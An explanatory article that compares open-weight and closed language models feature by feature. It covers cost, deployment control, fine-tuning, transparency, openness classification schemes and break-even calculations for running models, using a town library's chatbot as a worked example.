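# Open-weight and closed language models: judging cost, control, fine-tuning, transparency, reproducibility and redistribution separately

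## What a language model release consists of

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next in the text it is given. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on language models. Developers train a model by passing an enormous amount of text through the program and adjusting billions of numbers inside it to improve its predictions. Some companies keep the trained model on their own computers and sell access to it. Others publish the numbers for anyone to download, and a few also publish the training text and the programs used for training. A developer makes a separate decision at almost every stage of building a model and may be open at one stage and closed at another, although people usually label the whole release "open" or "closed".

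### From training data to a chatbot

Apertus 1.5 is a convenient model to follow through the stages because its makers published nearly everything. Two Swiss technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, made it with the supercomputing centre CSCS. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how they built the model in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion adjustable numbers.

The first part of a release is the training data. A program cuts the text into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes, each often a word or part of one. Pictures and sound can also become tokens. In Apertus, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens and a minute of audio becomes 2,400. The first Apertus, from 2025, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and version 1.5 continued with about 4 trillion more for the small model and 2 trillion for the large one. The team removed personal information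 from the text and dropped pages whose owners had told automated collectors to stay away. Small choices in such rules have large effects. In one collection of illustrated web pages, the team's rule removed about 2% of the material, while a stricter one would have removed about 96%. An outsider who knows only the name of a source therefore knows rather little about what went into a model. A developer can publish the data itself, an exact list of datasets and versions (as the Apertus team did), a vague description, or nothing.

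The next components are the training code and the computing power. The code shows the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the token that followed, and adjusts the model's numbers slightly to reduce the error. An accompanying recipe specifies details such as how fast to adjust the numbers and which data to use when. Towards the end of the main training, for example, the Apertus team cut one large web collection from 47.5% of the text to 20.5% and used more mathematics and programming code instead.

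All this runs on GPUs, specialised chips that do many calculations at once. The main stages for the small Apertus took about 225,000 GPU-hours, or some 26 years on a single chip. The large model took 1.5 million GPU-hours. A developer can publish its code, its recipe and the number of hours it used, but readers need their own chips to repeat the training, so most could not carry out even a complete recipe. Leading systems are more expensive to develop than Apertus. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing one from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

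Training produces a file of weights, the learned numbers that, with the model's code, produce its output. The file for the large Apertus model takes up 132 gigabytes, or roughly two bytes per number, and reading it would not show which texts the model was trained on. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and it needs far less computing than training. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with a big enough computer can run inference; otherwise, everyone has to go through the developer or a company it has chosen. Once the weights are published, nobody can recall the copies that people have already made.

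Weights normally come with a licence that sets out what the recipient may do with them. The Apertus team chose Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that permits commercial use, changes and redistribution. It also put the download behind a page that records the user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy.

At this point a model continues text, so it makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's behaviour. The Apertus team first trained the model on 3.7 million examples of the behaviour it wanted, of which only about 16,000 taught refusal of harmful requests and similar behaviour. The team then rewarded correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, and next trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones. It gave the small model one more round of training, based on a published charter of principles.

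Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at some tasks. On a test of finding and combining information in texts of 128,000 tokens, the small model scored 61.5% before fine-tuning and 18.9% after the first round. A round with long documents brought the score back up to 59.5%. Outsiders can examine this drop because the team published the weights from each stage. According to Xu and colleagues, most developers who release a model keep the data and aims of fine-tuning private. Some let customers pay to fine-tune a model on the developer's machines.

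The last stage turns the model into something people can use. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model GPT-5 from the product ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and processing of the content that goes through it. Programmers more often use an API, an interface that lets a program send requests to a model on someone else's computers, usually for a price per token.

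Whether a model is open-weight or closed, a provider serving it may put its own instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's first message, and may run filters that block some questions or answers. According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026), the great majority of closed models in chat products have a hidden, undocumented system prompt, which complicates research on them. Anthropic publishes part of Claude's system prompt, and the Apertus report includes its chatbot's prompt in an appendix.

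Even with Apertus, though, the hosted product includes more than the weights. The model can optionally work through a problem before answering, and it can call outside tools. These two features do not work properly together in this version, so the companies that host Apertus make customers choose one or the other. Someone who downloads the weights has the same problem but is not bound by the hosts' restriction.

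### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Three terms cover most releases. A closed model is one whose weights the developer does not publish, so that people can use it only through a product or an API. GPT-5 is an example. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence says about their use; Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 belong here. A fully open model is an open-weight model whose developer has also published the training code and the training data, or a full account of the data. Apertus qualifies, and so does the model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which came out with weights from every major training stage, data mixtures, training code, settings and the procedures for testing it. (Researchers have also drawn up scales with more steps than three.)

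Many people call all downloadable models "open source", a software term that fits models badly. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, from the industry analyst firm RedMonk, traces the sharing of source code to the first mainframe computers, whose makers freely shared it with customers because nobody had yet thought of selling software separately from the machine. Source code is the human-readable text of a program. With it, a programmer can see what the program does, change it and build it again. The open-source movement turned these abilities into the freedoms to use, study, modify and share software.

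A language model has no single equivalent of source code. Its weights let people use it and, through fine-tuning, modify it considerably, but studying it is harder. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) argues that studying a model in any meaningful sense requires understanding its training data or procedures. It uses the word "open-washing" for developers who have a reputation for openness without being substantively open. Llama is the usual example, since Meta publishes the weights and inference code but not the training code, and its licence restricts use. People who accept the four freedoms still disagree about which parts of a model a developer must publish to grant them.

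Open-source licences also fit weights poorly in legal terms, because they rely on copyright, and RedMonk points out that the law has not settled whether copyright applies to weights. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation submitted a licence written for models, OpenMDW-1.1, to the Open Source Initiative, the body that approves open-source licences. The discussion ran past 90 messages, and RedMonk could not tell whether the licence would be approved.

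A company can't be labeled open or closed either, because its release terms may differ from model to model. OpenAI eventually published the weights of GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed, and published weights again with gpt-oss in 2025. Alibaba released one size of its Qwen 3.8-Max under Apache 2.0 and a much larger one under terms that restrict commercial use.

### Six features that vary separately

Describing a release one feature at a time is more useful. Suppose a town library wants a chatbot to answer visitors' questions.

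| Feature | What it means | At the library |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Someone pays for computing whenever the model runs. | The library pays a supplier per token, or buys a machine and pays for the electricity. |
| Deployment control | Someone decides where the model runs, who sees the data, which version is in use and when it stops. | The supplier changes the version over a weekend, and on Monday the chatbot answers differently. |
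| Fine-tuning access | Users may or may not be able to train the model further. | Librarians train it on 500 of their own past replies to visitors. |
| Transparency | The developer discloses more or less about how it built and tested the model. | A librarian looks up whether the training data included the local language. |
| Weight access | The public either can or cannot download the weights. | The library keeps a copy on a computer with no internet connection. |
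| Redistribution rights | The licence may let people pass on the weights, or versions they have changed. | The library gives its adapted model to the library in the next town. |

The lower rows often don't determine the upper ones, so a library can have a model's weights without having low running costs or full control. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and RedMonk considers it impractical to run locally. A library that wanted K3 would probably rent it from a hosting company, and would again have to ask who sees its visitors' questions.

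Fine-tuning does not require access to the weights either. On 20 November 2026, Google made fine-tuning of its closed model Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available (Google Cloud, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, 2026). According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the customer prepares a file of examples, preferably at least 100 to 500, uploads it to Google's storage, chooses a model and a region, and starts the job. Google's computers do the training, and the customer then sends requests to the tuned model in Google's cloud. The library could train the model on its 500 replies this way without having the weights, but Google would hold the replies.

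OpenAI has offered a similar service and is winding it down. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, new users can no longer join, and models that customers have already tuned will run only until OpenAI retires their base models. The forum post *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, in which a customer quotes the company's notice, gives 6 January 2027 as the last day on which existing customers can start new training jobs. So the library can't tell from the label "closed" whether it can fine-tune a model, or for how long.

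The opposite case is a model that anyone can download but whose training data is secret. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documents of 41 releases against 24 requirements for disclosure about the main training. They classed 27 of the releases as open-weight but not fully open. Of these, 23 stated the size of the training data, one met the requirement on naming public datasets, and none gave enough information to reconstruct the data. The last result is partly due to the method, since Islam and Zaman used access to data and code to classify the releases. Still, developers of such models usually seem to disclose how much text they used without identifying it.

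Meta's report on the first Llama named the data sources and gave the share of each, but the later Llama reports that Islam and Zaman examined contain no equivalent list. *Instella* (2025) mentions that this kind of omission makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a model's training data contained the questions in tests it later did well on.

### Why reproducibility is not a seventh feature

Reproducibility is whether others can repeat a study and obtain the same result. It matters a great deal to researchers, but the table omits it because it depends on several features together, and on the kind of repetition intended. A developer cannot release it like a file or a licence.

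Rerunning a study, in which a second team puts the same questions to the same model, can depend on weight access, deployment control, transparency and redistribution rights. The team needs the same version of the model, and with a closed model the provider decides whether that version still exists. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of two versions of GPT-3.5 that researchers had compared in a published study; neither is available any more. A team that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using the same version. The team also needs to know about any system prompt and the settings of the original run, and differences in hardware or software can still change the output. If the model is no longer on the website that hosted it, a colleague with a copy can share it only if the licence allows redistribution. Repeating a study with new data, such as new questions for the same model,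 has much the same requirements.

Retraining a model requires the data, code and computing power to build it again. A release can allow retraining without allowing rerunning. For 48 of the experimental models in *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the recipes and test outputs are public but the weights are not, so anyone who wants to run one has to train it first. With Llama, people can run the weights but cannot retrace how Meta made them. Apertus comes close to allowing both, though the version 1.5 training alone takes about 2 million GPU-hours. Many of its image datasets are lists of web addresses, so whoever retrains the model may have to fetch the images again from sites that have since taken some of them down.

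## Describing a model feature by feature

Anyone choosing a model can write a one-page profile of each candidate, with a line for each of the six features and the source of the information. Several groups have published schemes for sorting models by openness, which help with some of the lines. They don't cover the others because their designers wanted to judge what developers release, while a library that wants a chatbot also has to pay for it and keep it running.

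### Writing the profile

The profile starts with the model's exact name, since a family name covers models of different sizes, dates and stages of training. Ai2, an American research institute, released the newest Olmo models on 30 November 2026. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, they are five small models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, and Ai2 published their training data, code and 1,707 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). But they are base models, which only continue text, so the library would have to fine-tune one before visitors could talk to it. Olmo 3, a year older, is the better candidate for the library because it includes a version that Ai2 has already tuned to follow instructions.

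The next feature to describe is how the library would use the model, because the same weights can have two different profiles. Apertus 1.5 came out on 24 July 2026, and the supercomputing centre CSCS is opening a hosted service through which its users, and by extension Swiss academics, can send requests to the model (CSCS, 2026). Others run Apertus themselves. The canton of Ticino built an in-house translation service on the first version, which keeps sensitive government documents away from commercial providers, and the Basel news outlet Bajour runs the model locally to prepare political news. An academic on the CSCS service can use the same weights as someone with a private copy, but CSCS decides which version the service runs and how long it stays available.

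The other lines should come from the developer's documentation, especially the licence and the model card, a page that describes a model's intended use, test results and limits. Each entry needs a date because terms change. OpenAI's fine-tuning service is closing, for example, so its entry would have been different a year ago. Writing "not disclosed" only after looking, and "not checked" otherwise, also helps, since a blank could mean either.

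Four profiles for December 2026 might look like this. The first assumes that the library uses Google's cloud, and the others assume that it runs the model on its own machine. The Apertus entries draw on the model card, Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*. The Olmo entries draw on Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post by a member of the team, except that the licence information comes from VentureBeat's *Ai2's Olmo 3 family challenges Qwen and Llama with efficient open reasoning*.

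| Feature | Gemini 3.8 Flash | gpt-oss-120b | Apertus 1.5 8B | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Google charges for use. | Free download; about 120 billion parameters to run. | Free download; 8 billion parameters to run. | Free download; 7 or 32 billion parameters to run. |
| Deployment control | Google runs the model and decides when to retire it. | The library chooses the machine and the version. | The library chooses, though the developers advise new weights every six months. | The library chooses the machine and the version. |
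| Fine-tuning access | On Google's computers, with the examples in Google's storage. | On the library's or a rented machine. | The same, starting from any of several training stages. | The same, starting from any of several checkpoints. |
| Transparency | No training data or training code. | A model card, but no training data or training code. | Training data, code and recipes. | Training data, code and logs. |
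| Weight access | None. | Anyone can download. | Anyone who accepts the terms and shares an email address and username. | Anyone can download. |
| Redistribution rights | None. | Apache 2.0. | Apache 2.0, with a separate acceptable-use policy. | Apache 2.0. |

Suppose the library requires that visitors' questions stay in the building and that it can share the adapted model with the library in the next town. Gemini meets neither requirement, however good its answers are. Kimi K3 is far too big for the library to run, so it is ruled out as well. If a librarian also wants to check how much of the training data was in the local language, that excludes gpt-oss-120b too, which leaves Apertus and Olmo.

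This result did not require adding the table's rows into a total. A different buyer, such as a shop that has no private data and wants the best answers for the least work, could reasonably choose Gemini from the same table.

### What the published schemes record

Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) sorts systems by how much access outsiders have. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) lists its six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open. The scale distinguishes well between degrees of access to weights. But it puts a downloadable model that anyone may sell on the same level as one whose licence forbids commercial use, and a closed model's level does not show whether customers can fine-tune it.

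In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) split openness into 14 dimensions. Five cover access to the source code, the data and weights of the base model, and the data and weights of the fine-tuned version. Six cover documentation: notes on the code, a description of the architecture (the model's internal layout), a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card and a data sheet describing the training data. The last three are a ready-made software package, an API and the licence. The researchers scored each dimension 1 (open), 0.5 (partial) or 0 (closed) and ranked the models by their totals. Among 40 text generators advertised as open, roughly the bottom third came with weights but little or no detail about anything else.

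Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) introduced the European Open Source AI Index, which they now run. It assesses models on 15 features instead of the original 14. In the version of 27 August 2026, the first Apertus, BLOOMZ (a 2023 model from the BigScience research collaboration) and Olmo 3 are in the top four of about 120 entries, and OpenAI's gpt-oss is about halfway down. That version did not yet include Apertus 1.5 or Kimi K3, so someone profiling a recent model may find only its predecessor.

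The word "open" can mean that a developer has released many parts of a model, or that the licences on those parts are free of restrictions. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) calls the first completeness and the second openness, and grades completeness only where the licences are open. Its lowest class, Class III, requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, test results, a model card and a data card. Class II adds the code for training, running and testing the model, along with the test data. Class I also requires a research paper, the training datasets, the code that prepared them and checkpoints from during training. Developers classify their own models through a web form, so a classification is only the developer's claim until someone checks it. Anyone who disagrees can file a dispute.

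A model either meets the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition or does not. To meet it, a developer must publish the weights and the code and describe the training data in detail, but may hold back some of the data itself. RedMonk judges that few have adopted the definition in its first two years.

On 29 May 2026 in Paris, the G7 digital ministers approved the newest scheme, a non-binding *Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language* that the Initiative had helped to draft. The ministers name five elements: use restrictions, weights, deployment code (needed to run the model), training code and training data. They combine these into four tiers.

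| G7 tier | Licence | Weights and deployment code | Training code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Open source | Yes | Yes | All of it |
| Open Source AI | Open source | Yes | Yes | All that can be shared, and a detailed account of the rest |
| Open Weights AI | Open source | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| Weights Available AI | Restricts use | Yes | Not required | Not required |

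The second tier is close to the Open Source Initiative's own definition but stricter about data. The ministers let a developer withhold training data only where sharing it is legally or technically impossible (Open Source Initiative, 2026). They also ask anyone who describes an AI as "open" to state which components are available and whether restrictions apply, which amounts to a short version of the feature-by-feature profile.

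The five elements do not cover running cost or deployment control. The ministers describe every tier as AI "released free of charge", but that refers only to the release, and the electricity and hardware still cost money. A model in the top tier can be more expensive to run than a closed model is to rent. The tier does not determine who controls deployment either, since a hosting company may be running the model. The library would have to fill in these two lines itself whichever scheme it consulted.

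### Where the schemes disagree

Two of the models in the profile table fit the G7 tiers fairly easily. Olmo 3 appears to belong in the top tier, given its licence and its published data and code. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is Open Weights AI, because it has an open source licence but no public training code. Gemini has no tier, because the typology does not cover closed models. Kimi K3 would be Open Weights AI if its licence placed no restrictions on use, and Weights Available AI otherwise.

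Apertus 1.5 is harder to place because its download comes with an acceptable-use policy. According to Xu and colleagues, all its training datasets are openly available for download, which points to the top tier, or to the second if some of the image links no longer work. The ministers define use restrictions as conditions in the licence, and the policy is a separate document, so on a literal reading Apertus keeps its high place. If a lawyer decided that the policy was in effect part of the licence, Apertus would fall to the bottom tier, below gpt-oss, with no change to its data or code. White and colleagues deny a class to projects that add acceptable-use terms to an open licence, so Apertus could be in their highest class or in none, depending on the same question.

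The European index and the G7 typology rank BLOOMZ and gpt-oss in opposite orders. BLOOMZ's developers published the training code, documented the data thoroughly and described the work in peer-reviewed papers, and the index places it far above gpt-oss. But as Dingemanse (2024) notes, the weights carry a Responsible AI License, which forbids certain harmful uses, so the G7 typology classes BLOOMZ as Weights Available AI, one tier below gpt-oss.

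White and colleagues report a similar disagreement over two older models, BLOOM (the base model of BLOOMZ) and EleutherAI's GPT-J. An approach based on degrees of openness had counted both as open. White and colleagues agree that GPT-J is open, since it has an Apache 2.0 licence, but class BLOOM as only "source-available" because of its use restrictions.

I don't think either ranking of BLOOMZ and gpt-oss is a mistake. In the index, the licence is one of fifteen features, and good documentation can make up for a restrictive licence. In the ministers' ranking, the licence determines the tier. A historian of language models would learn more from BLOOMZ, but gpt-oss is better for a company that wants to build a product without having to check a list of forbidden uses.

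### How a model comes to be called "open source"

Open-washing by the developer is one cause of wrong labels, and Liesenfeld and Dingemanse describe the case of Llama 2. Meta introduced the model as "our open source large language model", but people had to fill in a consent form to get the weights. The company described the training data only as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" and withheld more than a million human judgements used in fine-tuning. Llama 2's restrictive licence would make it Weights Available AI in the G7 typology. News outlets still repeated the company's label, and *Wired* and *Fortune* both put "open source" in headlines about Llama 3.

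Some models are probably mislabelled by honest mistake. Apache 2.0 is an open-source licence, so a developer who releases weights under it can truthfully say they have an "open-source licence", and readers shorten this to "open-source model". White and colleagues point out that many developers don't realise such licences were written for ordinary software.

A label can also be wrong when someone has adapted the model. White and colleagues describe people who fine-tune a model with a restrictive licence and publish the result under Apache 2.0, although they have no right to drop the original terms. If the library looked only at the adapted model's page, it could pass on weights it had no permission to share. It should also find the model that the adapted one was built on and read that licence. The European index helps with this because it names the base model beside most entries. White and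 colleagues also cite a finding that about 65% of the models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, had no licence.

RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* applied the ministers' tiers to a sample of 68 well-known models in 2026 and found that none met either open source tier. Of the 68, 28 were closed and 40 were downloadable. Twenty of the downloadable models had open source licences, which made them Open Weights AI, and the other 20 had restricted licences.

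A few came fairly close. IBM had published detailed training documentation but not the code, and DeepSeek had published part of its training code but not the whole pipeline. The count of zero also depends on the sample, because RedMonk left out Olmo and EleutherAI's Pythia, which it judged not competitive enough with the models it tracks. The count shows that a buyer choosing from the leading commercial models will not find open source AI, but it does not show that none exists.

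### Whether a single definition would be better

A feature-by-feature profile is of little use to an official who has to decide whether a model counts as open. The EU's AI Act gives open-source models some exemptions. In the February 2024 version, which Liesenfeld and Dingemanse examined, developers of these models did not have to prepare the full technical documentation. A regulator must either grant or refuse such an exemption, even if a model is only partly open. Public buyers have the same difficulty. If a council's rules favour open source, someone has to decide which bids qualify, and the losing bidder may challenge that decision in court. For decades, software could be classed as open or not by its licence, which worked because the licence settled most of what users cared about.

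People disagree about where to draw the line between open and closed models. RedMonk describes purists, who hold that nobody can independently rebuild a model without all of its training data, and pragmatists, who answer that the datasets are enormous and their licensing is complicated. Both have a point, and no single definition can satisfy both. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse worry more about how companies would use a definition. If a licence alone were enough to qualify, a developer could get the legal benefits by putting an approved licence on the weights, the part that reveals least about how a model was made. They compare this with fair-trade coffee, where they say multinationals adopted the label and weakened its standard.

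A total score avoids a strict division between open and closed models, but it hides whether a model has the feature a user needs. Take two imaginary models judged on the 14 dimensions. The first is fully open only on both sets of weights, the architecture, the model card, the software package, the API and the licence. The second is fully open only on the code, both sets of data, notes on the code, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper and a data sheet. Both score 7 out of 14, although they have no open dimension in common. The library could install the first but couldn't use the second, because its weights are unpublished. A researcher studying training data would want only the second.

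Changing the weights does not solve the problem. If the two data dimensions counted double, the second model would lead 9 to 7 out of 16, but the library still could not run it. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse chose equal weights for simplicity, and they expect companies to lobby for heavier weights on whatever is easiest to publish.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Unbundling AI Openness* that policymakers should judge each component separately, because different goals depend on different components. This approach still allows firm requirements, provided they concern the feature that matters for the decision. The library's call for bids could require downloadable weights and a licence that lets the library pass on modified versions. Both conditions have yes-or-no answers, and a supplier could not meet them just by calling its model open source. A legislator who wants outsiders to be able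 to inspect training data could likewise make publishing the data a condition of an exemption.

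## Working out what a model costs to run

Three of the four models profiled for the library are free to download, but that saves the library only the developer's charge for using the model. Someone still has to pay for the processors, the electricity and the staff who look after the machine.

The cost line of a profile starts with an estimate of use. Suppose visitors ask the chatbot 3,000 questions a month. With each question the library sends instructions and a few pages from its website, about 1,800 tokens altogether. The average answer is 200 tokens long. That makes 5.4 million input tokens and 0.6 million output tokens a month. The two need separate totals because providers usually charge several times as much per token for output.

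### Five ways to pay

A subscription to a chat product has a fixed fee per person. Librarians could use one for their own work, but a chatbot on the library's website has to send its requests through an API. API access can be much more expensive for heavy users. Fleming, Hackett and colleagues (2026) argue in *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* that physicists who build their own AI agents (programs in which a model carries out a task step by step) need grants to pay for API access, even though many could afford a subscription themselves.

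API prices are public. In October 2026, OpenAI's closed model GPT-6.1 Sol cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to the software developer Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. At those prices, the library would pay $10.80 for input and $6 for output each month.

A hosting company that runs an open-weight model also charges per token. Soon after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, seven providers were offering it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies. Willison (2026) reported in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that most of them charged $3 and $15, the same as Moonshot. So the library would pay more for this open-weight model than for the closed one.

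| Way to pay | What the bill depends on | The library's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | The number of people with accounts | Unsuitable for a public website |
| Closed model's API | Tokens | $16.80 a month for GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Open-weight model from a hosting company | Tokens | $25.20 a month for Kimi K3 |
| Rented processors | Hours, busy or idle | $176 a month for one card during opening hours, at an assumed $1 an hour |
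| Owned hardware | The purchase, then electricity and upkeep | About $2,000 for one card at 2025 prices |

The rented card is expensive for the library because it would be idle most of the time. A hosting company avoids this by serving many customers on the same processors. Renting by the hour makes more sense for someone with a large batch of work, who can keep the card busy for a day and then return it. An owner also pays for idle hardware, though Fleming and colleagues note that a university can use the same machine for other scientific computing.

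### Whether the model fits in memory

Anyone who rents or buys processors first has to check that the model fits. The rule is:

memory needed = number of parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

A billion parameters at one byte each take up one gigabyte. Many developers publish weights at two bytes per parameter, as the Apertus team did. Quantisation, storing each weight with fewer bits, can reduce this to one byte or half a byte, but it can also change the model's output. Working memory holds intermediate results for the text the model is processing, so it grows with the length of conversations and the number of people using the model at once.

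| Model | Weights at 2 bytes | At 1 byte | At half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| Qwen3-30B | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) lists the RTX 5090, a common consumer graphics card, with 32 GB of memory at about $2,000, and the A100, a common data-centre card, with 80 GB at about $15,000.

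Apertus fits on the consumer card at two bytes per parameter and leaves half the memory free. Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, fits at one byte but leaves only 2 GB for working memory, which could be too little for long documents or several visitors at once. Pan and colleagues also assign a model with 32 billion parameters to this card at one byte per parameter. Its weights alone would fill the card, so the owner would have to quantise it further.

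At one byte per parameter, gpt-oss-120b needs two A100s, which leaves 40 GB free. At half a byte, it would fit on one. It is a mixture of experts, a type of model that uses only some of its weights for each token. This makes it faster than a model of the same size that uses all of its weights, but the full set still has to be in memory.

Kimi K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download, or about 0.56 bytes for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters, so Moonshot has already published the weights in a compact form. They would still need twenty A100s, which would cost $300,000 and leave only 40 GB for working memory.

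### When buying hardware pays off

Pan and colleagues calculate how long an organisation would have to use its own machine before it had saved the purchase price. They compare the machine with a closed model's API that processes the same number of tokens:

months to break even = price of hardware ÷ (monthly API bill − monthly electricity bill)

For gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5, the calculation goes as follows.

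1. Two A100s cost $30,000.
2. Together they process 220 tokens a second, or about 139.4 million a month. (The paper describes a month as 20 days of 8 hours, but this total corresponds to 176 hours, or 22 such days.)
3. GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The formula treats a third of the tokens as input and two thirds as output, so the API bill is $58 plus $929, or $987 a month.
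4. The cards use 0.8 kilowatts. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, 176 hours of electricity cost $21.
5. Dividing $30,000 by $966 gives 31 months.

The break-even time depends heavily on which closed model is used for comparison. Against Claude 4 Opus, which cost $15 and $75, the same machine would break even in 3.9 months. On the paper's tests, gpt-oss-120b scored about 4 percentage points higher than Claude 4 Opus and about 5 points lower than GPT-5.

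The API bill and the break-even time also depend on the ratio of input to output tokens. Pan and colleagues describe a ratio of 2:1 as typical of real workloads, and their formula uses two output tokens for every input token. Most uses seem to have the opposite balance, since a model that answers questions about documents takes in far more text than it produces. With two input tokens per output token, the API bill falls to $581 and break-even takes 54 months. With nine, as at the library, the bill is $296 and break-even takes 109 months, or about nine years.

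Nine years is somewhat too pessimistic, because a machine can read input faster than it can write output. If most of the tokens were input, the two cards could process more than 139 million a month, and an organisation with enough work for them would break even sooner. But many providers discount input they have recently processed, such as instructions repeated with every question, which would lower the API bill further.

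The formula also assumes that the machine is busy throughout its working hours. If it had half as much to do, the original 31 months would become a little over five years. Pan and colleagues seem to overlook this in their advice to small companies. They say companies with fewer than 10 million tokens a month can break even on a small model within 0.3 to 3 months, but those figures assume 95 to 127 million. At 10 million, Qwen3-30B would take about 29 months to break even against GPT-5 instead of 2.5.

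Staff costs are the largest omission. Pan and colleagues list personnel and maintenance among the running costs but leave them out of the formula, and they suggest adding them in future work. In the gpt-oss-120b example, the machine saves $966 a month. If a technician costs $50 an hour, about 19 hours of work a month would use up the saving, and the machine would never pay for itself. The hardware price also covers only the graphics cards, not the rest of the server.

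Some omissions favour the API instead, because the owner can later sell the cards or load a better open-weight model of the same size. Neither would help the library much. Its chatbot would use about 4% of the two cards' capacity, and GPT-5 would have cost it $12.75 a month. Even with free electricity and no staff costs, the $30,000 machine would take 196 years to break even.

### The same calculation in late 2026

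Pan and colleagues used 2025 prices. According to Willison, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens in October 2026, twice as much as GPT-6.1 Sol. The table shows the same calculation with these prices and everything else unchanged, including the 2025 price of the cards.

| Mix of tokens | Against GPT-5, 2025 | Against GPT-6.1 Sol, October 2026 | Against Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026 |
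|---|---|---|---|
| Two output per input | 31 months | 30 months | 15 months |
| Two input per output | 54 months | 48 months | 23 months |
| Nine input per output | 109 months | 81 months | About 40 months |

Buying looks slightly better than it did a year earlier, but the comparison has become less fair. The machine in the example still runs the 2025 model gpt-oss-120b, while the API customer gets a much newer one. A buyer who needed the quality of the newer models would have to run something like Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, which requires hardware in a higher price range.

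Through Moonshot's API, K3.1 Pro costs the same as GPT-6.1 Sol, so the best open-weight models are not always cheaper than closed ones. But RedMonk put the price of K3, also an open-weight model, at about half that of Claude Opus 4.8 and a third that of Claude Fable 5.

The library's realistic purchase is a single $2,000 card to run Apertus. GPT-6.1 Sol would cost $16.80 a month, so the card would take about ten years to pay for itself, even without counting electricity or a librarian's time. The library would need a reason other than saving money to buy it, such as keeping visitors' questions in the building.

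### What users pay for open and closed models

The best-known price comparison is Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025). They collected daily OpenRouter data between May and September 2025 on how many tokens each model processed and what each provider charged. When several companies hosted the same model, Nagle and Yue used the lowest price above zero. They then matched the models with test scores from two evaluation platforms, Artificial Analysis and LMArena. They count any model with downloadable weights as "open".

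Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and received about 96% of the revenue. Weighted by use, open models cost about 16% as much as closed ones, or roughly a sixth, but scored about 90% as high on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* gives average prices per million tokens of $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, which is closer to an eighth.

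Nagle and Yue attribute much of the gap to competition. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5 on OpenRouter, while 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3 and had to compete on price, speed and quality of service. An organisation that is content with an open-weight model can also pay a host to run it instead of buying hardware. At 23 cents per million tokens, the 139 million tokens in the gpt-oss-120b example would cost $32 a month, only $11 more than the electricity. The real bill would be higher, because Nagle and Yue's price comparison uses input prices and covers a mixture of models. But even at three times that price, the $30,000 machine would take 33 years to break even.

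The sixfold gap compares the average prices of whatever models people were using, and some of the cheap ones were probably small models doing easy work. It therefore doesn't show that a user could replace a closed model with an equally good open one for a sixth of the price. For a closer comparison, Nagle and Yue looked for cases in which an available open model was cheaper than the closed model in use and scored higher. Moving that work to the open models would have cut average prices by more than 70%. OpenRouter, the source of the data, handled just under 1% of the market. Extrapolated to the whole market, the saving would have been about $24.8 billion in 2025.

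It's unclear how much of that money users were wasting. Test scores and token prices leave out reliability, the work of rewriting software for a new model, and trust in the supplier. Nagle and Yue say they cannot separate these explanations for why users choose closed models. The estimated saving does not include switching costs, which Nagle told Eastwood are a valid concern. He also thinks some companies stay with closed models because they mistakenly believe that using an open model makes their data public.

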